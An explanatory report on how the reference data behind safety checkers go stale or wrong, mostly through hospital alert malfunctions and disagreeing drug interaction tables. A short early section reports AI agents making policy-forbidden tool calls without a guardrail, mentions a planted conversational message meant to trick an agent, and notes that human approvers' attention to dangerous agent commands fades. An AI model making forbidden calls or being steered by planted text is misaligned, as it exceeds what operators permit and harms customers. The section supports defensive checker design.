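# Keeping the reference data of AI safety checkers correct and current

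## What a safety checker looks up, and how its data go wrong

A safety checker is a separate piece of software that examines what another system is about to do or output, then allows it, blocks it or flags it for a person. Hospitals run checkers on prescriptions, banks run them on customers and payments, and aircraft carry them to warn of high ground. A checker for an AI system is usually called a guardrail. Many checkers, including guardrails, compare the proposed action with stored facts, such as which drugs interact, which people are under sanctions, or what a company's refund policy permits. These facts make up the checker's reference table. Somebody has to compile the table and keep it current. If it contains errors or falls out of date, the checker still returns answers, but some of them are wrong.

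### Why the checker sits outside the AI system

Language models do not reliably follow the rules in their instructions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated customer-service work for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with each company's policy written out in plain language. The models acted as agents, meaning they could call software tools to change an order or issue a refund. Without a checker, they executed at least 33 calls that a formal version of the policy forbids. With a checker between the agents and the tools, they executed none. When the checker explained its refusals, the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%.

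An outside checker can also look up facts itself. Sankar and colleagues' checker reads the state of an order from the company's database and ignores claims made in the conversation, so a planted message saying that the customer has already agreed to a charge has no effect.

A safety checker doesn't have to use stored facts. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on AI agents, describes some guardrails in which a second language model classifies the text and others that extract rules from policy documents and test the agent's actions against them. One argument for stored facts is that the same input gets the same decision every time, and another is that a person can look up the reason for it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, object that nobody can trace a language model's conclusions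 back to a document, because its knowledge is stored in its parameters. In their prescription checker, a language model plans the check and writes the report, but the facts come from a database that stores each one with its source passage, and fixed rules generate the queries. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes a similar arrangement its central design recommendation, with fixed checks in control and a language model as an adviser with limited powers.

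Stored facts are also easy to change. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes agent software in which an operator can add a rule through an administration interface without retraining a model.

A checker is only as good as what people store in it. Sankar and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their checker admits only actions that its rules permit, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether the rules are right. A language model drafted the rules from the policy text and people corrected them by hand. The proof would not expose any error that remained.

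### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has taken Brenavil, a blood thinner, for years. Last week a hospital doctor added Teldizole, an antifungal tablet that makes Brenavil build up in the blood, which can cause bleeding. (Both drugs are fictitious.) The AI assistant at the patient's clinic now proposes to renew Brenavil for 90 days.

Before the renewal goes out, the checker converts the drug name in the proposal and every name on the patient's medication list into identifiers, the codes that the reference table uses for drugs. Brenavil is 4410 and Teldizole is 7725. The checker looks up the pair 4410–7725 and finds a row with the grade "severe". It then applies a rule, which is a stored condition and the decision to make if that condition holds. This rule blocks the renewal and sends it to a doctor if the grade is severe, and allows it if the grade is minor or the table has no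 row for the pair. Since the grade is severe, the checker blocks the renewal and sends it to a doctor.

Most pairs of drugs are harmless together, so an interaction table lists only the harmful ones, and a checker allows any pair with no row. But a pair that is missing because an expert examined and cleared it looks the same as one that is missing because nobody entered it.

Turning drug names into identifiers can be difficult because sources write the same drug in different ways. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview*, which describes the American naming system for drugs, gives the example of a common painkiller that one source writes as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and another as "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET". RxNorm files both under the code 198013. A checker that compared the raw names would treat them as two drugs.

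Utah announced a pilot of a system of this kind in January 2026, in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company checks prescriptions against a database of drug interactions. The pilot covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and it was still in its first phase after seven months. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in that phase. In the second phase, the company will review only a sample of 10% of cases, so there will usually be no doctor to catch an error in the interaction database.

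### Five faults

The data behind the Brenavil check can go wrong in five ways. Each can cause a miss, where the checker doesn't flag a case it should have, and most can also cause a false alarm, where it flags a case it should have let pass.

Suppose the drug regulator raised the warning on the pair from minor to severe in March, but the clinic's table still lists it as "minor" in June. The entry is stale, meaning that it was correct when it was stored but no longer matches the official source. The checker therefore allows the renewal, which is a miss. A stale entry can also block harmless renewals, for example if the regulator withdrew a severe warning after better studies but the table still had it.

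An entry can also be wrong from the start. An analyst reads the drug's label correctly and types "minor" for "severe", and the checker misses the case from the first day. If the analyst instead files the warning under the code of some other antifungal, patients on that drug get false alarms while patients on Teldizole get no protection. Updating more often does not help here, since each fresh copy of the table brings the same mistake with it. Such faults are common. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 faults in the alerts that hospital software shows to doctors and nurses, and 37 of them had been present since the alert went into use. (Their count takes in badly designed rules as well as bad data.)

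If Teldizole reached the market last month, the pair may not have a row yet. A missing entry makes the checker miss a danger if the table lists dangers, but raise a false alarm if it lists permissions. For example, if the clinic keeps a list of products that the AI may renew, and nobody has added the new 2 mg Brenavil tablet, the checker will block a good renewal.

With the fourth fault, every fact in the table remains true. The pharmacy gives Teldizole a new code, 9031, but the interaction row stays under 7725. The checker searches for 4410–9031, finds nothing and allows the renewal. Official codes also change in this way. The National Library of Medicine never reuses RxNorm's codes for standard names, and they mostly persist, but it remaps, splits or archives a few. Its lookup service for code histories, *getRxcuiHistoryStatus*, includes the example of Symmetrel, a brand of amantadine capsule.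 Symmetrel's code lasted from April 2005 to May 2009, and the library then pointed it to two successors, a generic product and a branded one. Only the generic is listed as active. A hospital with the old code in a rule has to notice the change and choose a successor.

A changed code can stop an alert or make it appear wrongly, depending on how the rule uses the code. Wright, Ai and colleagues describe a monitoring alert that is triggered by a drug and satisfied by a laboratory test. The alert stops appearing if the pharmacy changes the drug's code, but it keeps appearing after the test is done if the laboratory changes the test's code.

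Identifiers can match too much as well as too little. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software did not properly account for how a drug enters the body. Many of the lists involved identified drugs by ingredient alone. A list that covers "anything containing Teldizole" is accurate while the drug comes only as a tablet. Once the manufacturer releases a skin cream that hardly reaches the blood, the unchanged list produces false alarms.

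Finally, the table may be complete and correct while the checker uses only part of it. For example, the import of a 40,000-row file might stop at row 25,000, or the clinic's software might call the checker for new prescriptions but not for renewals. Either way, the Brenavil renewal would go through. If the lost rows were permissions, the clinic would see false alarms instead. *LEANGUARD* makes its guarantee conditional on every consequential action passing through the checker.

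Builders can design a checker so that some of these faults cause false alarms rather than missed dangers. The checker in *LEANGUARD* is fail-closed, meaning it refuses an action whenever a fact it needs is absent or garbled. This works for a broken record or a database that does not respond, but it helps much less with an interaction table, where safe pairs normally have no row. The clinic could also refuse any drug whose code appears nowhere in the table. That would catch the recoded Teldizole and probably the newly marketed drug, but it would also stop every harmless drug that has no known interactions. It would still miss a lost row for two drugs that each appear elsewhere in the table.

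### Silent misses and ignored alarms

A patient or doctor complains when the checker wrongly blocks a renewal, but a wrongly allowed renewal looks the same on screen as a safe one. If the patient bleeds three weeks later, nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the checker's reference table. A fault that produces no error message, only missing alerts, is called a silent failure. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) singled out alerts that fail to fire as particularly hard to detect.

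The 68 faults in the 2018 collection support this. In 33 of them an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The rest showed the wrong text or action, or slowed the system down. Users had reported 37 of the 68, and Wright, Ai and colleagues observe that users are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one. Missed alerts are therefore probably a larger share of all faults than of those found. Reviews of how often each alert fired turned up another 17 faults. These counts are good at exposing an alert that drops from a thousand firings a day to zero, but they would hardly change if a table lost one pair among thousands.

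False alarms are easier to see, but they can lead the people who receive them to ignore later alerts. Staff override up to 90% of drug interaction alerts, according to research reviewed in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, which lists inconsistent drug databases among the causes, along with low clinical relevance and poor visual design. Overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then pass over true alerts too, which leaves the patient no safer.

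How much this matters depends on what the alert can do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 0.99%. Mandatory alerts are meant for the most serious problems, so the difference is not due to the type of alert alone. Still, about 52,000 reminders had almost no effect, however accurate the data behind them. But a wrong entry at the mandatory level can keep a patient from getting a drug they need.

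People who supervise AI agents show the same habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also tested people on dangerous ones. A long run of harmless requests wore down their attention. According to Hyrax's company blog, they caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

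### From the official source to the running checker

The information in the row for Brenavil and Teldizole comes from an official source, here the regulator that approves the drug's label. For a bank, the source would be the government office that publishes the sanctions list. A data supplier turns the official text into coded rows and sells them. The operator, here the clinic, buys the table, adjusts it and installs it, and the running checker then loads it. The time a change takes to get from the official source to the running checker is the propagation delay. Part of this delay comes from the refresh interval, the time between one update of the checker's data and the next.

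An omission early in the chain passes to everyone further down. RxNorm takes its drug names from about a dozen outside sources, including commercial databases and official labels, and the National Library of Medicine says that if a name is missing from RxNorm, no source supplied it. A supplier can misread a label, as the analyst did above, or decide that a drug is too rare to cover.

The operator's choice of supplier matters as much. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced a table updated monthly with a cheaper one updated weekly. The new table covered fewer drugs and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or drugs unsuited to a patient's disease. The hospital could expect fewer stale entries but more missing ones. Operators also change their own data, which the checker matches to the supplier's table. Wright, Nelson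 and colleagues note that new medications often enter hospital drug databases daily or weekly, so a doctor may be able to order a drug well before a monthly interaction table includes it.

Faults can arise when an operator's changes are moved into the running checker. Hospitals usually build and test their alerts in separate copies of the software and then move them into the live one. Seven of the 68 faults arose in such moves, for instance when an analyst transferred a rule without its list of drugs. Several hospitals rebuilt each rule by hand in every copy, and some forbade testing in the live system, although only a test there would show what patients were getting. Wright, Ai and colleagues say the hospital is ultimately responsible for the content of its alerts, regardless of where it bought them, but want suppliers to provide the tools for monitoring them.

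Most of the evidence on how such chains fail comes from hospitals, aviation and banking. All three have run checkers against official data for decades, and outsiders examine their failures: accident investigators, financial regulators, and medical researchers with access to alert logs. AI guardrails are newer, and experiments on them tend not to measure these failures. Sankar and colleagues, for example, kept their rules fixed throughout the experiment. This made the comparison fair, but it cannot show how well the checker would work a year later, after the airline had rewritten its refund policy. The hospital evidence is also limited. Its largest collection came mostly from voluntary reports at 14 American sites, only two of them community hospitals, and had too little information on patient harm for the researchers to sort the faults by harm.

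## Hospital alerts that stopped when a drug's code changed

For more than two years, a safety alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston failed to appear for a growing number of heart patients. The hospital had given their drug a new code, but the alert's rule still contained the old one. Wright, Hickman and colleagues reconstructed this fault and three others at the Brigham from alert logs, source code and interviews with the system's developers and users.

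### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid underactive and less often makes it overactive, so the Brigham wants patients on it to have a thyroid blood test every year. The hospital had written its own outpatient record system, which showed a reminder to order the test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid result from the past year. The reminder rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40.

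In November 2009 the hospital changed its code for amiodarone to 7099, and nobody updated the alert rule. The fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to use this alert as an example while demonstrating the software for a comparison of record systems. The alert did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year without ever having a thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

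The number of alerts had fallen slowly, which helps explain why nobody caught the fault earlier. Patients who were already taking amiodarone in November 2009 kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug later had code 7099, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect until November 2010. The daily count then fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. A tester who used a patient record from before the change would have seen the alert work normally. The count jumped when the hospital added 7099 to the rule.

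To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault. The model allows for a steady trend over time and for quieter weekends:

expected alerts on a given day = a + b × (date) + c × (1 on a weekend, 0 on a weekday)

They chose a, b and c to fit the periods when the alert worked, then used the formula to estimate the number of alerts expected on each day of the faulty period. The total was 33,293. The system had shown only 23,519, so 9,774 were missing, or about 29% of the expected number. The estimate assumes that amiodarone use followed the same trend throughout.

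One patient could account for several of the 9,774 alerts in a single visit, because the record system generated an alert again whenever a new user opened the patient's chart or somebody changed it. A missing alert also did not necessarily cause a missed test, since some doctors would have ordered the test without a reminder and others would have ignored one. Wright, Hickman and colleagues say that the number of patients was probably smaller than the number of alerts, though still large. They do not estimate how many patients went without a test.

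### Three more faults at the same hospital

After the amiodarone discovery, the team graphed the daily count of each of the system's 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A lead-testing alert stood out immediately. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and this alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds who had no result from the previous six months. It had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

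The cause was hard to find. Staff had to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it listed no change to this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log that few people knew about. It contained several edits from around the right times, but a bug prevented the team from working out their order or dates. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after the alert stopped. Somebody had added two conditions, one on the child's sex and one on whether the child smoked, without filling in which sex or smoking status to match. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire.

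The analyst may have meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake. In that case, anyone who tested the edit would have tested the intended rule instead. The hospital had no regression tests, which are stored cases with known correct answers that staff rerun after every change. The linear model estimates a loss of 176,708 alerts over 850 days, or about 208 a day, though repeat alerts for the same child inflate this number too.

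The other two faults produced too many alerts. One began during a software upgrade, when programmers tidied up the code that processes reminders. They did not expect this to change any alerts, but reminders appeared for the wrong patients, often several times. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. The system produced 1,240,017 alerts while the fault lasted, compared with an expected 380,835. Users reported the problem at once, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

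The last fault began outside the alert software. An alert recommended antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. Its rule looked up these drugs in a separate drug classification service, which would make the rule easier to maintain. After somebody restarted the server behind that service, a database problem left the antiplatelet classes empty. No patient then counted as taking an antiplatelet drug, so the alert appeared for everyone with coronary artery disease. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams took weeks to find the cause. The alert fired 94,343 times over 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751.

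The same empty class could also have stopped an alert from firing. A rule that warned about bleeding in patients who take antiplatelet drugs would have found no such patients and given no warning.

The two faults that removed alerts each lasted more than two years, while the two that added alerts lasted a few days and 19 days. Four cases from one hospital are too few to prove a pattern, but one would expect this difference if hospitals depend on users to report faults. Even user reporting worked poorly at the Brigham, where users often knew about a malfunction while the developers and the people in charge of patient safety mostly did not.

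### A survey of 29 hospital information chiefs

The Brigham built its own record system, but most American hospitals buy theirs. To see whether other hospitals had similar trouble, Wright, Hickman and colleagues emailed a survey to members of a professional association for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 said their alerts had malfunctioned at least once, and 19 said this happened at least once a year.

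Changed codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 of the 29 sites, and upgrades of the record software had at 18 too. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites, but only nine sites had found any through ongoing testing and six through reviews of performance reports. Nobody was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

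The sample is small and self-selected. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to reply, so the 93% figure may well be too high for hospitals in general. But respondents could report only the malfunctions they knew about. The researchers did not ask which record systems respondents used, but they looked up the employers of 50 recent posters to the mailing list and found that 49 used commercial systems. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the problem extends beyond home-built software, but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

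### Causes of 68 malfunctions

Two years later, the same research group published the collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites. Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered most of the cases in 92 interviews at five health care organizations. They added others from an online form, alert counts and comments that users had typed when dismissing alerts. They sorted the cases by cause, how people discovered the fault, when it began and how it affected the alert.

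| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building a well-designed rule | 14 | An alert for an inhaled steroid also fired for the nasal spray, because the analyst had not specified the route |
| Mistake in the design | 11 | A rule for all heparins (blood thinners) listed only one kind |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | A monitoring rule lacked a new form of an epilepsy drug |
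| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Move from one copy of the software to another | 7 | An unfinished rule went live along with a tested package |
| New kind of value | 6 | The system began storing weights in kilograms, and rules still assumed pounds |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service returned empty classes |
| Alert text that did not match the rule | 3 | The text cited a diagnosis on the patient's problem list that was not there |
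| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody switched on a flu vaccine reminder for the season |
| Change to a shared component | 1 | An analyst edited a list of heart disease codes for one rule and broke another |

New codes, new kinds of value and failed outside services account for 20 of the 68 cases. In these 20, the rule stayed the same but something it depended on changed. The true number of reference data faults is probably higher, because some of the design and building mistakes were also errors in drug lists, as with the heparins.

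The new codes often came from another department. A hospital's pharmacy usually controls the list of drug codes and its laboratory the list of test codes, and either can change a code without the alert team knowing. At one medical center, an alert reminded doctors to check blood levels in patients who had taken carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, for a year. When a new brand called Equetro came out, the center added it to the drug list so that doctors could order it, but nobody added it to the alert's rule. The alert kept working only for patients on the older brands. An analyst found the gap after noticing in prescription data that orders for one older brand had suddenly dipped, because doctors were switching to Equetro.

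Thirty-one of the 68 malfunctions began after the alert had worked correctly for a time, and many of those went unnoticed for long periods. Testing uncovered only five of the 68, but this understates the value of testing, because the researchers mostly left out faults that testers had caught and corrected before an alert went live. The collection also includes the lead and antiplatelet cases from the earlier study, so the two are not independent evidence. *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) used the same scheme to organize expert advice on prevention.

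### Finding faults from alert counts

Every alert leaves an entry in a log, so a hospital can count how often each one fires and look for sudden changes. One hospital in the 2018 collection sent its orders for scans to an outside service, which returned advice on whether the scan was appropriate. A connection fault cut off the replies for four days. No user complained, but an automatic monitor flagged the problem when the alert's daily count dropped from more than 1,000 to zero.

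Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied the idea to five years of data from Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland. One reviewer inspected graphs for 226 alert rules and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. The team then reviewed change records and talked to analysts, pharmacists and clinicians. They confirmed four malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight of the changes, and could not classify the other nine.

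Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four confirmed faults before. One concerned enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a standard form, so it had put a dummy entry for the drug in the list that doctors searched, and the rule fired when somebody chose the dummy. In 2015, during routine maintenance, the pharmacy replaced the dummy with the real entry. Doctors then chose the real entry, and the alert went from firing between 60 and 100 times a month to fewer than ten. It still fired occasionally because a few doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favorites, much as leftover copies of code 40 had kept the Brigham's alert firing.

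Another alert reminded staff at a cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need for calculating chemotherapy doses. It stopped after the hospital discontinued the "department" named in the rule. In the record system, departments are mainly units for scheduling and billing, and they come and go without any visible change in the clinic. A third alert, for flu vaccination, had to be switched on by hand each season, and in two seasons the responsible analyst was on leave. (The flu case in the 2018 collection is probably the same one, since Kassakian contributed to both studies.)

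The fourth fault remains partly unexplained. Analysts had widened the list of drugs that suppress an alert about coronary artery disease, which should have made the alert rarer, but it became at least twice as frequent. The nine unclassified cases were even harder to explain, because some were up to five years old and the software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever somebody edited it.

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether a statistical method could replace the reviewer. They used control charts, which compare each week's or month's count with the long-run average. For counts, the standard deviation is normally taken to be the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 firings a month therefore has a standard deviation of 10, and the chart treats a month below 70 or above 130 as abnormal because it is more than three standard deviations from the average. It also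 treats eight months in a row on the same side of the average as abnormal, which helps detect slow declines.

The method needs a stable history, which only 154 of the 226 rules had. Among those, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the reviewer had picked, plus 44 that the reviewer had not. The reported sensitivity of 95% and precision of 29% measure agreement with the reviewer, most of whose picks were not confirmed as faults. A hospital that relied on the charts would have had to investigate 62 rules to find at most four confirmed malfunctions, though there could be more among the 44 extra rules, which nobody investigated.

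More elaborate statistical methods might do better. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarizes an earlier comparison of six methods, all of which detected the known malfunctions in the alert data. But that comparison does not show how many unknown malfunctions each method would miss.

All of these methods look for changes, so they are of little use against a rule that was wrong from its first day, because its alert count can be steady. More than half of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection were of this kind. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* also warns that a total count can hide how badly an alert disrupts the work of the people who get it.

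### Reading what users type

When doctors dismiss an alert, the software often lets them type a reason. Hospitals keep these comments for audits, but usually nobody reads them. A student at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes the Brigham, noticed that some were angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) followed up by examining almost two years of comments from the group's newer, commercial record system.

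The researchers examined the 120 rules that had attracted at least ten comments, reading up to 50 comments for each and comparing them with the patient's record and the rule. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement, together 27% of the 282 rules that had fired during the period. A single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to classify the rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have failed only occasionally.

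Several of the faults were in how a rule used its data. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a common heart drug, for patients with coronary disease who were not taking one. It also appeared for patients on carvedilol, a beta blocker, and one doctor typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The drug classification listed carvedilol under a combined class, "alpha/beta blocker", which the rule did not include. Another alert was for patients on the heart drug digoxin whose potassium was low or untested. If the blood sample had spoiled, the laboratory stored the word "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and the alert fired even if the patient had a recent normal result. After the hospital corrected the rule, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

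Alert counts revealed confirmed faults in fewer than 2% of rules in Oregon, while comments exposed problems in 27% of the rules at Partners. The hospitals and definitions differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but comments reveal many faults that don't change the alert count.

Reading comments also takes fairly little work. Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking rules so that staff could start with those most likely to be faulty. In a random order, about 12 of the first 20 rules would have had a problem. Ranking by how often users commented did worse, with eight. Ranking with a simple list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance gave 16, and ranking with a trained text classifier gave 17. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided that its staff could read them all and began sending them out in a daily email.

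Doctors can comment only on alerts that appear, so their comments reveal false alarms but hardly any missed alerts.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues collected nine medication-route cases that illustrate the difference. In four of them, an alert fired wrongly because it did not check the route. For example, transplant patients who swallow the immunosuppressant cyclosporine need regular blood tests, but people who use it as eye drops for dry eyes do not. Comments from annoyed users exposed three of these four faults.

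In three other cases, alerts failed to appear, and comments could not have helped. One organization had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not yet receiving it. Its list of treatments included every product containing varenicline, which until 2021 was sold only as a tablet to help people quit. That year regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database added the spray to the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the list. At several organizations, glaucoma eye drops suppressed an alert about heart drugs in the same way, because the drops contain a beta blocker.

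The third miss came from an attempt to reduce false alarms. A hospital had set its software to ignore duplicate prescriptions if the patient took the two drugs by different routes. This rule makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but it also hid cases in which a patient was receiving both an oral and an injected blood thinner, which is likely to be a mistake.

The remaining two cases involved tools that select patients. One tool, which recruited people on several blood pressure drugs for a study, also picked up users of minoxidil, which treats high blood pressure as a tablet and hair loss as a lotion. The recruiters had reused an existing list of blood pressure drugs, which shows how one bad list can spread. The other tool, which set priorities for COVID-19 vaccination, counted patients who had steroid injections in a joint as if they were on long-term steroids.

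Wright, Nelson and colleagues suggest checking the lists directly rather than waiting for an alert to malfunction. In their experience, a list that mixes drug forms that act on the whole body with forms that act locally is frequently wrong, and a simple database query can find them all. They also recommend an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available by a new route. Either measure could have caught the varenicline problem.

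### When hospital practice changes around the alert

Even a rule with correct codes can become outdated when the hospital changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at work. Using data on hospital patients from the first half of 2023, the reviewers sorted the alerts by how often staff overrode them and looked for turning points, where daily firings at least doubled or halved. They then showed the results to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians and software specialists, and interviewed staff about an alert that the panel did not recognize.

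Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been steady throughout the period, and staff overrode them about 95% of the time. The other three had risen sharply. The panel did not recognize one of these, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location, and came to account for almost 10% of overrides.

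The technical staff found no error in the rule and no change to it. But around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. It had also extended the alert, originally a tool for infection control specialists, to bedside nurses, many of whom were new and felt that this kind of monitoring was not their job. The team recommended showing the alert only to the specialists. The team left the long-term effect of its method on alert fatigue and patients to future research.

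The Mayo method is a quick way to find the alerts that waste the most time, and it needs no new software. It is much less useful for finding wrong data. Staff may override an accurate alert because it comes at a bad moment, and about half of the interruptions existed at least partly to satisfy regulations. The review also covered only alerts that staff had seen and overridden, so it would have missed any alert that had stopped appearing entirely.

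The patient's own record can also be wrong, and an up-to-date drug table does not correct it. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* pointed out that an allergy alert is inaccurate if somebody has recorded the allergy incorrectly.

The Oregon and Mayo reviews both left out drug interaction warnings. Kassakian and colleagues excluded them because hospitals buy these warnings from outside suppliers but write and maintain most other alerts themselves. The methods in these studies would also be hard to apply to a bought interaction table. The researchers decided whether an alert had malfunctioned by comparing it with what the hospital had meant it to do. Interaction tables often have no such agreed standard, because suppliers disagree about which pairs of drugs are dangerous.

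## Drug interaction tables that disagree with one another

Some heart patients take both atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and dabigatran, a blood thinner. Micromedex, an interaction table widely used in the United States, lists this combination as "major", with advice that doctors avoid it. Two other popular tables, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, list it as "minor", with no action recommended. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports many such disagreements. Of the 107 drug pairs that all three tables listed, only 39 had the same grade in each. A checker that blocks major interactions would therefore stop this prescription at a hospital that uses Micromedex and allow it at one that uses Lexicomp, even if the software at both worked perfectly.

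### What an entry holds

An entry usually contains the names of the two drugs, grades for the severity of the interaction and the evidence for it, and advice for the doctor. Micromedex entries also cover how soon the effect appears, its probable mechanism and the supporting studies, according to the *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* of Merative, which owns Micromedex. W3C (2019), the web standards body, published a report on the minimum information an entry should hold and noted that existing collections differ in coverage and accuracy.

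Many entries contain much less information than that. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared Micromedex with the British National Formulary (BNF), a drug reference used throughout Britain, and with the French medicines regulator's national table. Only 31% of the BNF's drug pairs had an evidence grade, and 65% had "unknown" severity.

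The tables' severity grades measure different things. The BNF's grades describe the expected harm, so "severe" means the interaction may threaten life or cause permanent damage. The French grades are instructions to the doctor, from "contraindicated" (do not combine) down to "take into consideration". Micromedex mixes the two, with "contraindicated" at the top and three grades of harm below it.

Editors often have to grade an interaction on limited evidence. In Micromedex, only 9% of the pairs had the top evidence grade, which requires controlled studies that clearly establish the interaction. For another 71%, the evidence strongly suggested an interaction, but good controlled studies were lacking.

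A missing entry is even harder to interpret. *Interactions médicamenteuses* (2023), a list of changes to the French table from the French regulator, ANSM, explains why a drug might have no interactions in the table. For example, clinical studies may have ruled an interaction out, or nobody may have followed up a worrying laboratory result in people. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Swiss table MediQ shows a question mark for combinations its editors have not yet described.

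### From a new finding to a new entry

Each editor at the publisher Elsevier watches certain groups of drugs for new approvals, revised labels, trials and treatment guidelines, according to *What are Clinical Pharmacology's editorial policies?* (2025). A licensed pharmacist then updates the entry, and a managing editor, also a pharmacist, checks the new text before release. Wolters Kluwer's *Drug information editorial excellence and integrity* describes a similar system for the company's tables, which include Lexicomp and Medi-Span. More than 70 pharmacists work on them, and they revise the interaction entries together with the main article on each drug.

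The editors also decide whether a finding deserves an entry. Merative accepts a study of at least six people, or a case report that scores at least 5 on a scale for judging whether an interaction caused the harm. It rejects interactions known only from studies in animals or laboratory dishes.

A change to a drug's label doesn't necessarily change its entry in an interaction table. Merative follows an expert group's advice that a table may depart from the official label if the label conflicts with the evidence. ANSM, by contrast, has told doctors to rely on the labels. It announced in *Thésaurus des interactions médicamenteuses* (2026) that it had stopped updating its national table, after health professionals and drug companies reported conflicts between the table and the labels. The last version dates from 15 September 2023, so a checker that still loads it will keep returning answers from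 that date. ANSM's slides from a June 2026 meeting also record complaints that the table did not give its sources and that the update process was unclear. According to the minutes, ANSM's *GT Amélioration des processus* (2026), the old table will stay online for another year, and the agency has informed the publishers of prescribing software.

Suppliers state very different update schedules. Merative advertises daily updates to its combined drug and disease content, and Elsevier releases changes as they are ready. The National Library of Medicine lists the drug database of First Databank, another large American supplier, as updated weekly. The BNF's publishers update the digital version monthly and the printed book twice a year, according to *Recent updates from the BNF (BNF 84)*. In *Drug Interactions from The Medical Letter*, TDS Health promises updates at least every two months, or within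 48 hours if the American drug regulator releases critical information.

Most of these schedules describe how often the supplier releases updates, so they do not show how long editors take to act on a finding. The customer can add further delay. QS/1, which sells pharmacy software, offers First Databank's updates either in real time or quarterly. A pharmacy that chose quarterly updates could be using data that is three months old, even though the supplier updates it every week.

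Corrections can also reach some users later than others. The BNF's printed entry for co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that combines two drugs, left out the interactions of one of them, trimethoprim. The publisher, Pharmaceutical Press, corrected the digital versions in June 2019, but readers of the book had to wait for the September edition.

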